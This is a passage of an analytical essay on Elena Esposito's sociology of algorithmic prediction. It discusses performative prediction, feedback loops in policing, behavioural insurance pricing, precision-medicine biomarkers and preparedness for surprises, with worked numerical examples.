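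The sociologist Peter Moskos doubts that offenders respond as the model requires. He says drug dealing is racially segregated, so a supplier who loses black couriers to the police will probably send more of them instead of recruiting white ones. In *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), a reply to the book, Yoram Margalioth argues that profiling is always efficient if the police do it properly. That is compatible with the table, since police who knew both elasticities and wanted to reduce crime would leave the checks where they were. The legal scholar Katherine Barnes argues in *Against Judgment* (2008) that the fault lies in the goal the police pursue. In the economic model Harcourt attacks, police maximize successful searches, and she thinks real police may do the same because they can count successful searches far more easily than crimes that never happened.

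Harcourt's second argument, the "ratchet effect", is closer to Esposito's idea of blindness. Suppose that offending in A and B never changes, and that each year the police divide their checks in proportion to the previous year's arrests. In the first year they check both groups equally and make two-thirds of their arrests in A. In the second year A gets two-thirds of the checks and accounts for four-fifths of the arrests. By the fourth year A gets 89% of the checks, although it still commits only two-thirds of the offences. As Barnes says, this happens only if the police forget that their own choices produced the data. Dividing arrests by checks would give them the right rates, 10% and 5%, every year.

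### Stable predictions

Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of such loops, which goes back to a dispute in economics recounted by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what it forecast. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved that this influence does not make accurate forecasting impossible. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, with no sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication, as the figure of 5.3% did in the earlier mortgage example.

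Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* has the smallest average error on D(θ*) of all the available models.

Engineers can retrain a model repeatedly, looking for a version they would have no reason to replace after collecting data while it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining finds such a model if the data do not change too much from one model to the next and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

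One of their examples is a bank that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Take a group of very risky borrowers, 70% of whom would default at the ordinary rate. Let p be the default rate that the bank forecasts for them and y the rate that results, with

y = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

If the bank forecasts that 70% of borrowers will default, it raises the interest rate, and 74% default. The bank retrains its model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The forecasts settle at 75%, where 75% default. This forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, yet 5 in every 100 borrowers default only because of it. The bank cannot see this in its data, which all come from borrowers who paid the higher rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

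Another forecast has a smaller error than the stable one. If the bank forecasts 83%, about 77% of borrowers default. The forecast is now 6 or 7 points too high, but the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the outcomes are closer to certain and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the smallest error after everyone has reacted *performatively optimal*. Here the optimal model is worse for the borrowers than the stable one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A company that judges its models by accuracy alone has a reason to steer, which is a more exact version of Esposito's worry about a narrowing future.

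Later papers give further reasons not to be reassured by stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model whose error is largest once people have reacted to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictions that pass every practical test of accuracy even though they shape outcomes, but questions whether such predictions are worth having.

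One technical remedy for the blindness is to explore. The bookshop can show the poems to 100 visitors picked at random. By its own estimates, it will sell about 5 copies, when showing thrillers would have sold 10. It will actually sell about 15, and so learn that its estimate for the poems was too low. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to try several machines to learn which pays best. Barnes's proposal that police use an unbiased sample, and Harcourt's that they choose whom to check at random, rest on the same idea.

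Exploration has greater drawbacks outside a bookshop. A bank would have to lend to people it expects to default, and police would have to stop people they have no reason to suspect. Moskos finds it hard to picture random enforcement outside airport security and traffic patrols. Esposito mentions exploration only in an endnote, where she describes it as illuminating but risky and possibly futile. It deserved more space in her argument, because operators can remove some of the blindness if they accept these drawbacks. Some would remain, since a shop can't use random recommendations to learn about a book it doesn't stock.

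### Memory and fantasy

Esposito also worries about overfitting, in which a model learns the details of past examples so closely that it performs worse on new cases. Suppose a shop sorts its customers into 100 types, has records of four customers of each type, and wants to predict what share of each type will buy a product. The true shares vary around 50%, typically by 10 percentage points. A simple model predicts the overall average for every type, with a typical squared error of 0.01. A complex model predicts the rate among the four recorded customers of each type, and its squared error is about 0.06 because the samples are so small. With 100 customers of each type, this error falls to about 0.0024, and the complex model is better.

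Statisticians call the simple model's error *bias*, because its assumption is too crude, and the complex model's error *variance*, because a different four customers would have given a different answer. Esposito is right that big data does not automatically solve the problem, because thirty yes-or-no facts about each customer define more than a billion types, and most of them will have no customers.

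She then pairs bias with memory and variance with fantasy, and writes that complex systems tend to have high bias, meaning that they adhere to the past. In the textbook account, including that of the *Deep Learning* textbook she cites, complex models instead tend to have low bias and high variance. This damages her argument. The complex model is the one that memorizes its examples, and its guesses about a fifth customer are fanciful because it fits the first four too closely, so memory and fantasy are not opposites here. She also suggests that simple models are "more open" to the new, but a model that predicts the average for everyone treats nobody as unusual.

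Her preference for simpler systems came from the machine-learning literature, and that advice is now also dated. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error on new cases can rise as a model grows, as in the textbook account, and then fall again once the model is large enough to fit every training example. Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), argues that older theory can explain this, because a very flexible model can still favour simple solutions among all those that fit the data. This work fits the end of Esposito's chapter better than the middle, since at the end she doubts that forgetting is the best cure and describes modern society's memory as "capable of forgetting more because it can remember enormously more".

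But Belkin's result is about new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. Esposito's example of overfitting is a system that learned from right-handed users and does not recognize a left-handed person as a user. Such a system might work perfectly for every new right-handed user, in which case its failure comes from missing training data rather than overfitting. Her worry still applies when the future differs from the past. Larger data sets will include left-handed people, but they cannot record how people will respond to a product or a law that does not exist yet.

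### Storms do not read forecasts

Esposito's claim that algorithms "predict the future shaped by their prediction" is much too broad for the natural sciences, because she does not restrict it to predictions about people. In August 2026 *Nature* published *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, on a model whose training data included nearly 5,000 past storms. The model's forecasts had no effect on where the storms it forecast went, yet according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

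The model also fits poorly into her division between probabilistic forecasting and algorithmic prediction. It is a machine-learning system and, like algorithmic prediction, deals with a particular case, here a single storm. But it now produces 1,000 possible courses for each storm, and forecasters derive probabilities from them. The errors of such systems need not be circular either. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are, an error that involves no reaction to the forecast.

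Esposito partly acknowledges the limit. In an endnote on predictive policing, she writes that the people police target react, unlike the earthquakes on which developers modelled the software. Some later writers are less careful. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls performativity the fundamental condition of all applied machine learning, on the ground that systems in use at least change behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reserves the term for predictions that affect the thing they are about. On that definition, a forecast of a hurricane's path is not performative, even when it changes behaviour. In 2025, for example, the DeepMind model helped the US National Hurricane Center to warn Jamaica early about Hurricane Melissa, which gave people time to prepare. A forecast of the number of deaths would be performative, because people would leave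 if they believed it.

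## Whether a predicted future can stay open, 2020 to 2026

Most of Esposito's evidence that algorithmic prediction narrows the future came from other people's research, such as Harcourt's work on profiling. With a five-year grant from the European Research Council, she then set up PREDICT, a project on what insurers, doctors and police forces do with such predictions. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, is titled *Algorithmic prediction in insurance, medicine and policing*. In it, the researchers ask what happens to institutions that depend on shared uncertainty when that uncertainty is gone. Insurance is the clearest example, because people buy it when they don't know who will have the accident.

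### Why insurers need uncertainty

Suppose that 100 drivers each face a possible loss of 10,000 in the coming year. Ten of them have a 20% chance of this loss and the other ninety have a 2% chance. This invented example ignores the insurer's costs and profit. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, the insurer expects 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.02 = 3.8 losses, or 38,000, and charges everyone 380. If it can tell them apart, it charges the risky drivers 2,000 and the safe ones 200.

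When nobody knows which drivers in a pool are risky, a shared premium of 380 protects each driver against having an accident and against turning out to be a bad risk. Better information removes the second protection. Once the safe drivers know they are safe, a rival insurer can offer them 200, and the ten risky drivers left in the pool will have to pay 2,000. This is one reason why the sociologist Alberto Cevolini and Esposito call shared uncertainty a resource. In *From pool to profile* (2020), they warned that individual prices could leave the people who most need insurance unable to afford it.

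They also wrote that pricing each customer separately, in "segments of one", would almost automatically end the pooling of risk. That doesn't follow, because the ninety safe drivers still don't know which of them will crash, and their premiums of 200 add up to 18,000, enough to cover the 1.8 losses expected among them. An insurer can also pool a 2% risk with a 3% risk and charge each driver for their own risk. Pooling ends only when forecasts become certain, so that a driver who will crash pays 10,000 and everyone else pays nothing.

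In *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, Cevolini and Esposito (2022) distinguish subsidisation, in which one group of policyholders pays part of another group's costs, from risk spreading, in which members of a pool share the losses that happen to fall on some of them. Individual pricing threatens subsidisation but leaves risk spreading in place.

Even the subsidy can survive without uncertainty if the law requires it. In 2011 the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different prices, although insurers knew that women had fewer car accidents. In Cevolini and Esposito's illustration, women who used to pay €60 and men who used to pay €100 now all pay €80. Many countries also restrict insurers' access to genetic information. So a society can keep sharing risks after insurers learn who is risky, but it then needs political agreement to do so, which it didn't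 need when insurers couldn't tell.

For the 2022 study, Cevolini and Esposito interviewed eight managers and data specialists at Italian insurers and international software companies. The insurers sell policies under which a black box or phone app records how fast, how far and how roughly a customer drives. They still start with ordinary statistics, which might give a 40-year-old man from Milan with a Fiat Panda and no past accidents a 10% chance of making a claim next year. His driving data then help the insurer judge whether he is better or worse than others like him. Many customers wanted the initial discount of up to 25% and had little interest in their scores. One company gave up such policies because customers never downloaded the app.

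Cevolini and Esposito (2025), in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, drew on twelve more interviews, which covered health and life insurance as well. They report that insurers still calculate premiums in the traditional way and use behavioural scores only to give rewards. A software provider described the approach as "all carrot and no stick". But unless the scheme reduces claims or attracts safer customers, somebody has to pay for the discounts, and a driver who gets none pays more than a driver who does.

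By 2025 Cevolini and Esposito were more worried about proactive insurance, in which a company monitors its customers and coaches them to prevent losses. They draw on François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, who argued that nineteenth-century social insurance separated compensation from blame. An injured worker could count on money even if he had been careless, and no longer had to rely on a benevolent employer. Ewald called insurance a "liberator of action" because people with cover dare to do more. Cevolini and Esposito fear that proactive policies will bring blame back. Someone who exercises every day to earn rewards may not want to share costs with someone who never exercises.

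They also fear that insurance will become an "inhibitor of action". Snapshot, a policy from the American insurer Progressive, advised customers to "drive less overall". A mother who drives at night to bring her son home from a nightclub would lose points, although she is being careful. A baker, who has to drive before dawn, would lose them every working day.

None of this shows that policyholders have become less willing to share or take risks. The interviews were with people in the industry, and the authors say it is unclear whether customers follow the advice. One Italian insurer had noticed slightly fewer accidents among monitored drivers, though the accidents were no less serious. Where the coaching works, its effect on the openness of the future is hard to judge. A driver who puts down his phone gives up very little, and the cyclist he would have hit can go on with her life. Cevolini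 and Esposito consider the ventures that cautious people might abandon, but not the ones that an accident would have ended.

### Police predictions made to fit a shift

In her 2022 book, Esposito wrote that algorithms manufacture the future they predict. A PREDICT study of the German police suggests that people play a large part in this. Maximilian Heimstädt and Simon Egbert followed the designers of a crime prediction system in a police research unit for 12 months. According to Bielefeld University, which hosts the project, *Actionable predictions* (2025) found that the designers adjusted the statistical predictions to fit their own assumptions about what officers on patrol could act on. They changed the number of predictions, the time each one covered and the area it applied to.

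In an example with invented numbers, a system scores 2,000 squares on a city map every evening and rates 300 of them as risky, but the police have only ten cars. The designers could show only the ten highest scores, merge neighbouring squares into ten larger areas, or stretch each prediction over a week so that the cars can take turns. Each choice would send officers to different streets, even though the scores are the same.

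Heimstädt and Egbert call this work calibration, though not in the statistical sense. They conclude that designers, not the algorithm itself, make a prediction actionable. This weakens Esposito's contrast between statistics, which provide general information, and algorithms, which provide guidance on what to do in a particular case, because people in this unit had to add much of that guidance. It also means that people could change the guidance. For example, a unit that decides how many squares to show could add a few at random, as Harcourt recommended, to learn about places where the police seldom go. But fitting predictions to what officers can use does not show whether crime falls.

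Esposito draws fairly hopeful conclusions from her own fieldwork on the police. In *Algorithmic crime prevention* (2024), she and Egbert studied a geo-analysis unit in a state criminal police office and argued that digital techniques could help the police work more closely with local communities. The German forecasts concern places, unlike Chicago's list of people. Egbert has pointed out elsewhere that the police are now moving towards platforms that combine data about individuals. He has also argued that prevention based on predictions can restrict what citizens can do, including those who never meant to commit a crime.

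### What doctors can make happen

Esposito's best example of a prediction that leaves the future open comes from precision medicine, in which doctors use large amounts of data, including a tumour's genes, to choose a treatment for one patient. The central term is *actionability*. A finding is actionable if doctors can base a treatment decision on it. In a 2024 article, Esposito and colleagues explain actionability through biomarkers, measurable signs such as a mutation or the level of a substance in the blood.

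A prognostic biomarker indicates how a disease is likely to develop, and a predictive biomarker indicates whether a patient is likely to respond to a particular treatment. The invented figures below are the shares of patients whose cancer has not grown after a year.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Marker P present | 30% | 40% |
| Marker P absent | 60% | 70% |
| Marker Q present | 40% | 75% |
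| Marker Q absent | 40% | 40% |

P is prognostic because patients who have it do worse with or without the drug, and the drug adds ten percentage points for everyone. Q is predictive because the drug helps only patients who have Q, though Q is unrelated to how untreated patients do.

One mutation can indicate several things. In a healthy woman, a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene means a higher risk of breast cancer. In a breast cancer patient, it can indicate how likely the cancer is to return and that she is suitable for PARP inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme cells use to repair their DNA.

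Esposito and colleagues argue that a predicted future can still be open, because a predictive biomarker tells doctors what they can make happen but leaves open what will happen. They contrast this with Elias Canetti's play *The Numbered*, whose characters are named after the ages at which they will die and can do nothing with that knowledge. A patient with marker Q, however, can choose between two courses, and even after she has chosen, nobody knows how her case will turn out. Following Luhmann, Esposito and colleagues argue that the value of such a forecast lies in how quickly people can correct it when things go differently.

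This is a good answer to the question in their title. It also deals with performativity, since the forecast includes the action that people will take because of it. But it departs less from probability than they suggest. To learn that Q is predictive, researchers have to compare groups of treated and untreated patients, and they find a difference between two probabilities. Doctors made such forecasts long before machine learning, for instance when they told smokers how much they would gain by stopping.

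The authors reply, in effect, that the uncertainty in precision medicine has a different form. They say that it refers to tiers of actionability and no longer to how ignorant an observer is:

- **Tier 1A:** an approved drug acts on the mutation.
- **Tier 1B:** the drug is experimental.
- **Tier 2:** drugs exist for other molecules in the same biological pathway.
- **Tier 3:** nobody knows what the mutation means.

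These tiers rank what doctors can try, but a patient in tier 1A will still want to know the probability that the drug will work. Here too, actionability depends partly on institutions outside the prediction. Her mutation may have moved up from tier 1B when a regulator approved the drug, without any change in her tumour.

Their claims about opacity fit some cases better than others. They argue that oncologists now rely on algorithms nobody fully understands, and that an explanation, if there is one, comes after the treatment. With BRCA and PARP inhibitors, the explanation came first. In 2005, before doctors tested the treatment in patients, two research teams reported that cells without a working BRCA gene die when a drug blocks PARP, because they have then lost two ways to repair their DNA.

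Dominik Hofmann and Esposito later studied how hospitals make these decisions. They observed molecular tumour boards, meetings where specialists discuss a patient's molecular data and recommend a treatment, and interviewed the participants. In *The Role of Algorithms in Molecular Tumour Boards* (2025), they report that algorithms were crucial at every stage of processing the data, yet nobody at the meetings mentioned them. One reason they give is that the technology is remote from clinicians' training. They think the boards make the technology usable in medical decisions, and do this more effectively the less anyone notices the technology.

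This finding raises a difficulty for the 2024 article. If a forecast is valuable because people can correct it quickly, somebody has to notice when the software is wrong. When a drug fails, the tumour may have resisted it or the software may have misread the mutation, and doctors who never talk about the software are badly placed to tell which. Their silence may still be harmless. Surgeons seldom discuss the software in a scanner either, and laboratory staff may check the results before the board sees them.

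Statistical methods have not disappeared from medicine. Esposito, Angelini and Schneider (2024) examined articles on epidemiology from 2000 to 2019 and found that clinical research, which is closer to individual patients, broadly followed the trend in algorithmic methods, while research on whole populations followed the trend in statistical ones. Esposito's distinction between the two kinds of forecasting seems to describe a division of labour better than the replacement of one by the other.

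### Preparing for good surprises

*Can we use the open future?* (Esposito, 2024) considers events that nobody has thought of, which all these forecasts leave out. Esposito takes from Luhmann the idea that a future can be more or less open. *Futurization* makes it more open by allowing for more numerous and varied future presents, while *defuturization* makes it less open. She wants decision makers to defuturize as little as possible and compares two ways of doing so.

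One is future-making, in which people imagine a future and work to bring it about. The sociologist Jens Beckert, for example, has studied how companies do this with business plans and economic forecasts. Esposito objects that such efforts often lead to something nobody imagined, especially when other people are trying to make futures of their own.

The other is preparedness, which she distinguishes from readiness. A city with earthquake-resistant buildings and an evacuation plan is ready for an earthquake. Preparedness is for surprises that the city cannot list in advance. In a stress test, the organizers stage an emergency so that participants can practise being surprised, without assuming that the real one will look like it.

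People have used preparedness only against threats, and Esposito proposes using it for opportunities as well. She relies on John Kelly and David Stark, who studied how organizations responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and saw similarities between the qualities that help an organization recover and those that help it innovate. Such an organization has contacts across departments, more than one way of doing things, and competing ideas of good performance. Stark also describes traders who use models to ask what they might be missing. This usefully adds to Esposito's account of the financial crisis by showing that models can make their users doubt themselves as well as make them overconfident.

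But spare contacts and rival goals cost money every year, and an organization can hardly work out how much to spend on surprises it cannot imagine. It is also doubtful that people should always defuturize as little as possible. Passengers can plan their day because a railway timetable rules out many possible trains. An insurance contract commits the customer's money but, on Esposito's own account, frees the customer to act. Such commitments close some possibilities and open others, and Esposito offers no way to weigh them against each other.

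The article also gives a different cause of defuturization from her 2022 book. It names planning with statistics, as Luhmann had in 1976, and hardly mentions algorithmic prediction. The joint article on medicine even describes algorithms as helping people to use contingency "without reducing it".

### Hong's objection and the limits of the warning

The media scholar Sun-ha Hong takes a darker view in *Predictions without Futures* (2022). As Esposito and colleagues present his argument, algorithmic prediction works as a "cosmogram", a picture of how the world is ordered, and its value does not come mainly from correct forecasts. The cosmogram gets people used to believing that prediction is possible, even though events keep refuting that belief. In a footnote, Esposito and colleagues agree that correct forecasts are not the main point, but they think predictions are useful because they support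 the decisions people have to make now.

The reply is too short to settle the matter. Only a comparison with decisions made without the prediction can show whether it improves decisions or just makes them look well founded. Clinical trials can provide that comparison for a drug and its biomarker. The German designers' efforts to suit their officers do not, and Hong could take those efforts as a sign that the police value predictions for other reasons. Each view may well be right about different uses of prediction.

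Esposito has not softened her warning about insurance. The "inhibitor of action" of 2020 reappears in 2025 in much the same words. But she is hopeful about cancer treatment and some police work, so it would be more accurate to say that she has narrowed her warning to certain uses. There are good reasons to treat these cases differently. A cancer patient usually wants her doctors to prevent what they predict, and she can refuse the treatment. A driver may lose a discount over a journey that would almost certainly have ended safely, and a man whom the police watch because of a score has no say. Esposito has not turned such differences into a rule, however, and the conclusion of the article on medicine is about algorithms in general.

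Her article *Answer Engines and Other Communication Partners* (2026) treats language models as partners in communication and does not change this account of prediction.
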